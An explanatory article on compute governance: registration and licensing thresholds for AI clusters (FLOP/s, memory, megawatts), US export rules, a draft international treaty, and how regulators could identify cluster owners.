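# Registering and licensing AI compute clusters and the channels that distribute open model weights

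## What it means to register or license compute and model weights

Registration and licensing of AI compute are proposed ways for governments to track or control the very large groups of computer chips on which companies build advanced artificial intelligence. A registration rule requires the owner of such a group to report it to an authority, while a licensing rule requires the owner to get the authority's permission to run it. Related proposals would impose the same kinds of duty on people who publish finished AI models for anyone to download, and on the websites that store those models. The United States had a reporting duty for large groups of chips from October 2023 until January 2025. Legislators, researchers and companies have since proposed many variants, some for national law and some for a treaty.

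### Training, weights and clusters

A present-day AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples from an enormous body of text, images or other material, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called an open-weight model.

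Training an AI model is the step that takes the most computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips, whereas a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. The network matters as much as the chips because they constantly exchange intermediate results during training, so ordinary methods could not train a large model on a hundred thousand chips spread across as many homes.

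Rules in this area use two units that look almost alike. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts arithmetic steps and gives the size of a job, as kilometres give the length of a journey. FLOP/s counts steps per second and gives the speed of a machine. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both: it set reporting thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations for a training run and $10^{20}$ operations per second for a cluster. Dividing one by the other gives the time that the smallest reportable cluster would need for the smallest reportable run:

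$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

That is a best case, since real clusters run below their rated speed. At a third of that speed, the job takes about five weeks. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the order's cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster a tenth that size would fall below the threshold but could still finish the same training run in a little under a year. So rules written in FLOP and in FLOP/s can cover different companies.

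### Registration, licence, identity check and ban

Registration and licensing differ in kind because they put the burden on different parties. When parents register a birth, the registrar records it and has no power to refuse. Executive Order 14110 worked this way for clusters, requiring companies to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) to make this duty a standing regulation. Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds would have had to report every quarter, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

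A register gives officials information, but they need a separate legal power to stop anything alarming they find in it. A bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted for Congress keeps the two separate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review the largest developers, but the Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge.

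Licensing, by contrast, makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. Someone without a driving licence may not drive, however well they would do it. The applicant has to make the case, and the authority can set a test, attach conditions and take the licence away. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar system for AI companies, with charters modelled on the oversight of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Sastry and colleagues list the standard objections to licensing compute, which are that it could keep out smaller competitors, concentrate power, and invite the largest firms to capture the regulator. A register raises these worries much less, though it creates a file of commercially and strategically sensitive information that spies would like to have.

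A know-your-customer (KYC) duty falls on the business that serves the customer. A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account, and an airline checks a passenger's before boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) uses both examples to argue for similar duties on compute providers, the companies that rent computing power to others. The customer needs no permission from the state and may never file a form. The provider verifies the customer's identity, keeps records and, if the law requires it, reports certain customers.

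Under a ban, people cannot apply for permission. For example, a driver cannot get a permit to fill up with leaded petrol in a country that has outlawed it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a US bill, would be such a ban. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would permanently end sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote use of them from there.

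Actual rules tend to combine these instruments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, but it does not ban US chips, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Suppliers must therefore ask who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to answer and nothing else settles the doubt, the law presumes that the supplier knew, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The identity check thus supplies the facts that determine whether a licence is needed. An official text published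 in the Federal Register in January 2026 instead makes rigorous KYC procedures by the recipient a condition of licensed chip exports to China.

A licensing requirement can also come close to a ban. A US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models. Officials were to presume approval for a list of allied countries and refusal for all others, so exports to the others were effectively banned, even though exporters could still apply. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) lists the allied countries.

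An export licence covers sending chips abroad or, under the November rule, what foreign data centres do with them afterwards, but not simply owning a cluster. The Bureau previously held that renting out computing power needed no export licence, because no chip, software or technology moves to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the rule as a significant exception to that guidance, and notes that the Bureau had asked Congress for a law giving it such authority.

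### Government licences and model terms

"Licence" has a second meaning in AI, and the two are often confused. Developers usually publish a model with a document, also called a licence, that states what users may do with it, such as whether they may sell products built on it or must credit the developer. Here, these licences are called "model terms". They are set by the model's owner, not the state. If a user breaks them, the developer can choose whether to sue for breach of copyright or contract, whereas a government licence is binding regardless of what the developer wants.

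If the law required a permit to publish a model, a developer who published without one would break the law even if its license terms let anyone do anything with the model. Strict license terms would not count as government approval, and they work poorly as a substitute for regulation. Sastry and colleagues observe that societies rely mainly on intellectual property, contracts and criminal law to stop unsanctioned copying of information, and that these tools are far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. A company that gives its model away also has little reason to pay lawyers to pursue the copies.

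### Why compute is an attractive target

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make it.

Large compute clusters are detectable because of their size. At the time of the paper, Amazon's cloud division had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Buildings that large need permits and grid connections, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, at a cost. A bigger problem is that satellite photographs can't show what the computers inside a building are doing, and most large data centres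 do mainly non-AI work.

Compute is excludable because someone always physically possesses the chip. A user must own or rent it, and the holder can cut off a renter's network access or shut off the power. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Refusing a licence can therefore keep an applicant from using the machines.

The capacity of a cluster is fairly easy to quantify, because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed, memory and network bandwidth. The amount of compute that a given training run has used is much harder to check from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none of them can independently verify those figures by technical means. Regulators can therefore quantify the use of compute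 only if companies report it honestly.

The supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. A government can therefore start tracing chips from the sales records of a handful of companies. This concentration is probably the least durable of the four properties. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues noted Chinese progress in making advanced chips, and Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes controls built into the hardware practicable is getting shorter.

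All four properties concern how easy compute is to regulate. Whether regulating it reduces danger depends on how strongly compute is linked to capability. The link has been strong for general-purpose models, and developers have spent ever more on compute because it kept producing more capable systems. But better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and some specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. Sastry and colleagues concede both points. They treat training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, which seems about right, and they advise regulators not to regulate small-scale computing.

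### Weights under the same four tests

The paper grades compute "high" on all four properties. It grades a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability and "high" for supply-chain concentration. These grades are judgements, not measurements. They apply to trained models in general, and open-weight models do worse.

The "medium" rating for excludability seems to average two very different situations. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers can cut off any customer, as long as nobody steals the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer loses this control, because deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. One person's use also doesn't reduce what is available to others. The US government had the same problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption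 algorithm.

Copies of a model are also hard to find, because running one takes too little hardware to be noticeable from the building or the electricity bill. But a service with many users needs thousands of chips in data centres, so an authority could find a large commercial service based on an open-weight model even where it would miss a private copy.

Anyone can check the size of a weights file, but the size does not show how many copies exist or what the model can do. Cheap further training can change a model's behaviour, including by making it less safe, without changing the file's size. Regulators usually use training compute as the measure instead, which again means relying on self-reported figures.

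The supply of model weights is concentrated only until they are released. At most a few dozen organisations train frontier models, but once one of them publishes its weights, anyone who downloads them can become a supplier. Many of the original suppliers are also beyond the reach of US law. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more American releases, describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI.

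A state can place duties on a known developer before model weights are released and on known hosts afterwards, but it cannot realistically keep a register of copies. The US export licence of January 2025 fits this pattern, since it applied only to closed weights, which their owners could still withhold.

### The law in December 2026

No country is known to require a permit to operate a large AI cluster or to publish model weights. The nearest thing to a general licence for compute was the US AI Diffusion Rule, which also contained the export licence for closed weights. Its system for chips was worldwide, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) recounts, but it applied to exports, and the Commerce Department never enforced it. Malaysia may introduce something like a cluster register. Its trade minister has announced that data centres will have to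 disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a small outlet.

In the summer of 2026, the United States debated restrictions on open-weight models. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed a public letter opposing them. Members of Congress have also said that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

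The status of the proposed US cluster-reporting rule is unclear. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that it was still on the spring 2025 agenda at the final-rule stage. No final rule appears to have followed. Pending federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts new efforts after that but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

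| Measure | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to chips | Export licence with KYC duty | In force since 19 November 2026 (interim rule) | Jones Day |
| US rule on chip exports to China | Export licence with KYC condition | Issued January 2026; no repeal reported | Federal Register |
| EU AI Act, models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Duties on developers, no licence | In force | Ansari |
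| US Executive Order 14110 | Registration and KYC duty | Revoked January 2025 | Ansari |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Export licence for chips and closed weights | Rescinded November 2026 | Katten |
| US cluster-reporting rule | Registration | Proposed September 2024, not final | Export Compliance Daily |
| Malaysian data-centre disclosure | Registration | Announced only | The Vanguard USA |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Reporting, audits and emergency orders | Bill | Crowell & Moring |
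| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Registered evaluators, court orders | Private draft | Baker Botts |
| National AI Charter Act (US) | Licence for AI companies | Framework, not introduced | Broadband Breakfast |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Ban and pause | Bill | Crowell & Moring |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (US) | Ban on top chips for China | Bill | Lau and colleagues |

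## Setting the size at which a cluster must register

A register of compute clusters needs a minimum size, because otherwise every gaming computer would have to be registered. The minimums that governments and researchers have put forward differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The US government chose $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would cover any set of more than 16 H100s. Some rules and bills set the minimum in megawatts of electricity instead of computing speed.

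### The American cluster duty

Executive Order 14110 applied to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security began in January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, would have made reporting routine.

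To count, a cluster needed a theoretical maximum speed for AI training above $10^{20}$ operations per second and links faster than 300 Gbit/s connecting its machines "transitively". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to one cluster even though no cable runs from A to C. The network condition therefore determined which machines formed a cluster, which then had to meet the speed condition to be reportable. The Bureau presented these figures as an update to the order's technical conditions and asked for comments on them.

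Owners would have emailed the Bureau every quarter about any such cluster that they had acquired or planned to acquire in the six months after the notice was due. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer them. An owner with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The duty would have covered US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone else in the United States.

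The draft said surprisingly little about the clusters themselves. The four topics that the Bureau's questions had to cover all concerned models: training activities and their security, who holds the weights, the results of safety tests, and other safety information. The order required owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power, and the Bureau could have added questions about both. But a company that only rented out its machines would have learned little from the draft about what it had to disclose.

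CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute. Encode AI, an advocacy group, supported the rule and wanted the Bureau to keep the power to change the thresholds. The Bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, its highest estimate of how many would have to report, that is about 330 hours each, which is not much for firms that can afford 100,000 H100s. CCIA's request for guidance was better founded, because the draft left the measurement of compute ambiguous by a factor of two.

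The quarterly reports never began, because President Trump revoked the order three months after the comment period closed and no final rule is known to have followed.

### From computing speed to training time

Whether a line is in the right place depends on what a cluster just below it could train. If $C$ is the size of the training run in FLOP, $S$ is the cluster's rated speed, and $u$ is its utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice), then the training time is

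$$t = \frac{C}{u \times S}$$

Assume 16-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 40%, which is fairly typical of large runs. A cluster at the American line would finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the order's threshold for training runs, in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

Sixteen H100s, at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s each, would take far longer over a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the largest that the draft treaty would generally allow:

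$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.4 \times 16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.58 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

Scher and colleagues calculate that the same job would take two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs twice as many operations per second as at 16 bits. Both answers are defensible, which is a problem for anyone drafting a statute. The American rule counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a precision, so its threshold corresponded to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. The Bureau and an owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have disagreed about whether the rule applied.

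The draft treaty avoids this by also defining size by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 at 16 bits, this is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the product stays the same. A future American rule could use the same measure.

The formula also works backwards. Given a training run that worries the regulator and the longest time a developer would be willing to spend on it, one can solve for the smallest cluster that matters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes the longest worthwhile time from a model by researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute:

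$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

Here $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on training. If a run takes longer than $T$, a run started later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman puts the annual growth factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5. Their natural logarithms add up to about 2.67, so $T$, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

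A cluster needs about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, or about 21,000 H100s, to complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in 4.5 months at 40% utilisation. The American registration threshold was nearly five times higher. A commercial developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a sensible schedule using a cluster that did not have to be registered. The separate duty to report the run covered this case as long as the developer was honest. But the threshold was too high to catch dishonest developers, which is where a cluster register is most useful.

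### Registering anything above 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their treaty can therefore leave very little computing power unobserved. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between them totalling more than 25 Gbit/s, or work on a job together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would count, as would one rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which is about as fast as 164 H100s.

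Governments, rather than owners, would submit the register to an international body within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The treaty would also require all registered chips to be in facilities open to inspectors.

The threshold of 16 partly reflects the limit on training runs. Rahman estimates that under such a treaty, with chips and algorithms improving much more slowly than today, the longest worthwhile run would last about two years. In that time, 16 H100s running at 16 bits and 40% utilisation would complete about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is under the limit. On Scher and colleagues' own assumptions, they would just reach it. The threshold is therefore about as high as it can be without letting a single unregistered set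 of chips complete a prohibited run. This leaves almost no margin for error, but the draft allows the threshold to be lowered to eight.

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 H100s because few individuals own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because a lower line would be harder to enforce. They describe all their numbers as best guesses. They mention a staged version, in which clusters of more than 100,000 chips would have to comply within ten days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would probably work better, because a new authority could gain experience with a few large owners before it dealt with thousands of small ones, though it would also give states more time to hide chips.

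The threshold is closer to ordinary consumers than the price suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. At that rate, 49 gaming cards would exceed the treaty's threshold. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes hardware that was designed for other purposes but can be effectively repurposed, so a small animation studio might well have to register its rendering machines.

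### What the network condition adds

The American draft required fast links as well as high computing speed, so a cluster of any size with slower links would have stayed off the register. This would have exempted few existing clusters, since links of 400 Gbit/s or more are standard in modern data centres, according to Rahman. But an owner who wanted to avoid registration could have installed slower links and accepted some loss of efficiency.

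The same trick would fail under the draft treaty, which counts chips in the same place together however slow their links are. The treaty instead uses the 25 Gbit/s figure to prevent a household's broadband from accidentally making its computer part of somebody else's cluster, since internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

Network speed is probably going out of date faster than any other criterion. Newer training methods need the chips to exchange results far less often. According to Rahman, some could in theory work with less than 100 Mbit/s, 3,000 times slower than the American threshold. Fast links will still distinguish a purpose-built training cluster from an office full of computers, but their absence will be increasingly weak evidence that a group of chips can't train a large model.

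### Why memory belongs beside speed

During training, the chips' memory has to hold the model's weights along with several working values for each one. In Rahman's simulations, this comes to about 14 bytes per weight, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, can hold a model with about 91 billion weights. Chips with fast links between them can split a larger model, but splitting one over an ordinary internet connection is slow and wasteful, so the memory at each site largely determines how big the model can be.

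A limit on speed does not limit memory, because the ratio of memory to speed varies between chips. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, is about a third as fast as an H100 but has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty A100s together have slightly less computing speed than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, over three times as much. If a register counted only speed, all 50 could stay off it.

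The size limit matters most for training pooled across sites, which Rahman's simulations suggest could get around existing and proposed compute thresholds using only unregistered hardware. He proposes that a cluster should register if it exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s. In his simulations, adding the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The added cost would not stop a government or a rich company, but the extra sites might be a bigger obstacle, since each needs equipment, premises and staff who could reveal the operation.

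The treaty's current text already includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit, although Rahman describes its threshold as based on speed alone. He considers the burden added by a memory limit minimal because a standard eight-chip server has only 640 gigabytes. That seems too optimistic for universities. A laboratory with three old eight-chip A100 servers has 1,920 gigabytes but less computing speed than eight H100s, so it would have to register because of its memory alone.

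Memory would not work as the only criterion either. Google's TPU v6e chip is almost as fast as an H100 but has just 32 gigabytes. Forty of them would stay within a 1,280-gigabyte limit, although they are as fast as 37 H100s. A memory limit also gets stricter as manufacturers put more memory on each chip. The same limit exempts 16 H100s, but only eight of Nvidia's 144-gigabyte GH200s or six GB200s with 192 gigabytes each. Regulators would have to raise it periodically to keep exempting the same kind of owner.

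### Registers that count megawatts

In June 2026, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Congress, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. The bill would require anyone operating an AI data centre with a rated capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency on matters such as energy and water use, pollution and electronic waste. Adjacent or connected sites would count as one. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information, and could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) points out that the bill sets no amount for the fine and gives the agency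 no extra money. The bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The bill is not about AI safety, but it would record more large clusters than the executive order did. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 50 megawatts can run about 39,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. About 39,000 H100s could complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 75 days. A cluster at the order's threshold needs about 129 megawatts for its servers alone.

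The reports might even reveal computing speed. The Senate text before the U.S. Congress requires the agency to write guidelines for reporting several figures, including "performance per watt." Multiplying performance per watt by the site's power supply would give a rough estimate of its computing speed, unless operators managed to withhold the performance figure as a trade secret.

Electricity is a useful measure because utilities already meter it and operators have difficulty hiding it at this scale. But the company that runs the building often doesn't own the chips. If three companies each rented 20 megawatts in a 60-megawatt data centre, only the operator would report. If one company ran three unconnected 20-megawatt sites, nobody would report them. The bill applies to a facility's total power once it houses AI infrastructure for one of the listed purposes, so a mixed site might also cross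 the threshold mainly because of ordinary web hosting. And because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, a fixed threshold in megawatts lets clusters with more and more computing power go unreported.

Other American measures use different thresholds. S. 4213, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would require annual reports to state governments on data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. An executive order of July 2025 uses a threshold of 100 megawatts of new load for AI to define a data-centre project, but does not create a register.

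The EU's threshold is much lower. The Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. That is enough power for about 390 H100s. The scheme covers sites regardless of what their computers do, so most of those listed will be running ordinary business computing. An AI regulator could use it as a list of sites to check, but would need another source to find out which of them contain AI chips.

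### The objection to compute thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the American rule for relying on computing power at all. It argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that a model trained with a great deal of compute might pose little threat, while a better-performing model trained with less might be much more dangerous. It wanted performance-based thresholds that regulators would adjust as AI changed. It also noted that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the same department as the Bureau, had recommended in draft guidelines that developers judge risk by capability.

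Scher and colleagues agree that capability would be the better measure, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas the size of the training run is known in advance. This argument seems decisive for a rule about plans for the next six months, because there is no model to test yet. It is even stronger for clusters, because a cluster itself has no model capabilities to test, and the point of registering it is to know that it exists before somebody trains something dangerous there.

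The Center's objection does hold against a fixed threshold. At the rate Rahman cites, algorithms improve enough each year to reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. After two years, a cluster one-ninth the size could train an equally good model in the same time. Computing power also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.37 a year, so the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $100,000 by 2030. Each year, a fixed speed threshold would therefore cover more owners of no particular importance and miss more clusters that could train a capable model.

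Encode AI proposed letting the Bureau revise the thresholds, as the executive order had told the Commerce Department to do. But the thresholds would have to fall to keep up with better algorithms and rise to spare small owners. The Bureau seems to have been thinking of raising them, since it wrote that updates might limit how many additional companies the rule affected.

Baker and colleagues decline to name an exact size for a "large" cluster because no specific quantity is known to be especially significant. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. The threshold in any proposal is therefore partly arbitrary, and in practice the choice depends on how many owners the authority can handle.

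### How many owners would have to register

The Bureau estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 US companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters. The number must be higher now, since companies have built many more data centres with faster chips. But it is probably still small, because 100,000 H100s cost about $2.5 billion at Rahman's figure of $25,000 each. A reasonable guess is 10 to 30 owners worldwide.

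The 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183 would cover perhaps 30 to 100 operators, judging from an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. More must have exceeded 50 megawatts, and construction has continued since. But many data centres belong to the same few cloud companies, some are outside the United States, and not all run AI.

The number of owners with more than 16 H100s is much harder to estimate. Suppose the world has computing power equal to ten million H100s, 5% of it is outside the large companies' data centres, and the clusters there average 100 chips. There would then be 5,000 such clusters, or nearly 17,000 if the average were 30 chips. These inputs are only plausible, but they would have to be quite extreme to bring the total down to a few hundred.

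| Line | H100s at the line | Time for $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time for $10^{26}$ FLOP | Owners or operators covered (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 16 H100s | 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Thousands worldwide |
| EU directive, 500 kW | 390 | 75 days | 20 years | Hundreds in the EU, most without AI clusters |
| S. 4213, 25 MW | 20,000 | 36 hours | 149 days | 50 to 200 in the US |
| H.R. 9183, 50 MW | 39,000 | 18 hours | 75 days | 30 to 100 in the US |
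| 2024 US rule, $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 to 30 worldwide |

The times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and the chip counts for the power-based lines leave out cooling.

Public data cannot narrow these ranges much. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of AI clusters and estimate that it contains only 10–20% of those that meet their definition. Coverage is better for the largest clusters, with a match for about half of the largest known training runs. By owner, coverage is 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and zero for Apple. The dataset includes only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, so an outside count would be most likely to miss Chinese owners.

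## Finding the owners of large clusters, and the clusters nobody reported

An authority building a register of AI clusters could find most of the computing power quickly. The few makers of AI chips invoice a buyer for each chip, and utilities and planning offices learn about the largest sites before the chips arrive. Owners are harder to find when clusters are smaller and chips are resold or transferred more often. Unregistered compute is computing power the authority has no record of, whether because the rules exempt it, officials overlook it or the owner hides it.

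### Which record leads to which owner

| Who has the chips | Records that identify them | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Company accounts, factory orders | Very little |
| Hyperscale clouds | Grid connections, building and generator permits, accounts | Which chips are in which building |
| AI laboratories | Their own announcements, contracts with clouds | Whether they own or rent a cluster |
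| Smaller GPU clouds | Makers' sales records, advertising | The site, if they rent floor space |
| Universities and ordinary firms | Public tenders, invoices | Private purchases through dealers |
| Resellers | Invoices, customs declarations | Where the chips went next |
| Holders of smuggled chips | Customs figures that don't match, online listings, informants | Most of the chips' journey |

Outsiders can estimate chip makers' output without seeing their sales records. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Officials can also demand a maker's customer list. In May 2025, US Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice and Commerce (2026). Legal 500's *The Megaspeed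 Investigation* (2026) warns companies that buy through distributors that the government may examine their purchases in a supplier's files before contacting them.

Hyperscale cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large data centres. These often need permits for gas turbines as well as the building permits and grid connections that any large site needs. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI used land-use maps, turbine permits and aerial images to estimate that Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, drew about 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion to build.

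AI laboratories publicise their models but often train them on somebody else's chips, so the owner to register may be a cloud company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found official confirmation of the cluster used for only a third of the largest known training runs. Identifying who rents a cluster is mainly a task for the cloud companies.

Smaller GPU clouds, sometimes called neoclouds, rent out AI chips but often lease their own premises, so a planning permit may identify only the landlord. The chipmaker's sales records are more useful, unless the chips were sold through a distributor.

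Universities are easier to find than private firms of the same size, because public bodies usually have to publish tenders, while an ordinary company with 40 chips in a server room publishes nothing comparable. Records can reveal even buyers who have reason to be discreet. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. One of the routes it identified was direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

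Resellers may hold chips for only a few weeks. If a chip changes hands three times in three countries, an investigator needs three sets of invoices, and one dishonest dealer can break the trail.

### How much outsiders can already see

Pilz and colleagues built the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* with automated Google searches, existing lists such as the Top500 ranking, and manual searches for each system's chips, owner and location. They counted a system if it stood on one continuous campus and was at least 1% as fast as the fastest AI cluster at the time. The dataset covers about 500 systems, dating from 2019 to early 2025, which made up 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Coverage depended heavily on the type of chip. They found 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google then used only internally and seldom discussed.

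Companies often publicise their largest clusters and have no reason to list the others. Chinese owners also had a reason to disclose less, because announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to US sanctions. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500. Owners would have a similar reason to stay off a voluntary register if officials used its entries to decide whom to punish.

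Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers compile its data-centre database. They find candidate sites through news reports and satellite images, study the permits and company disclosures for each one, and then use models to estimate its power, compute and cost. Cooling equipment is a particularly good clue, because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat that the equipment has to remove. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which republishes the figures, also lists grid-connection queues and substation capacity among the sources.

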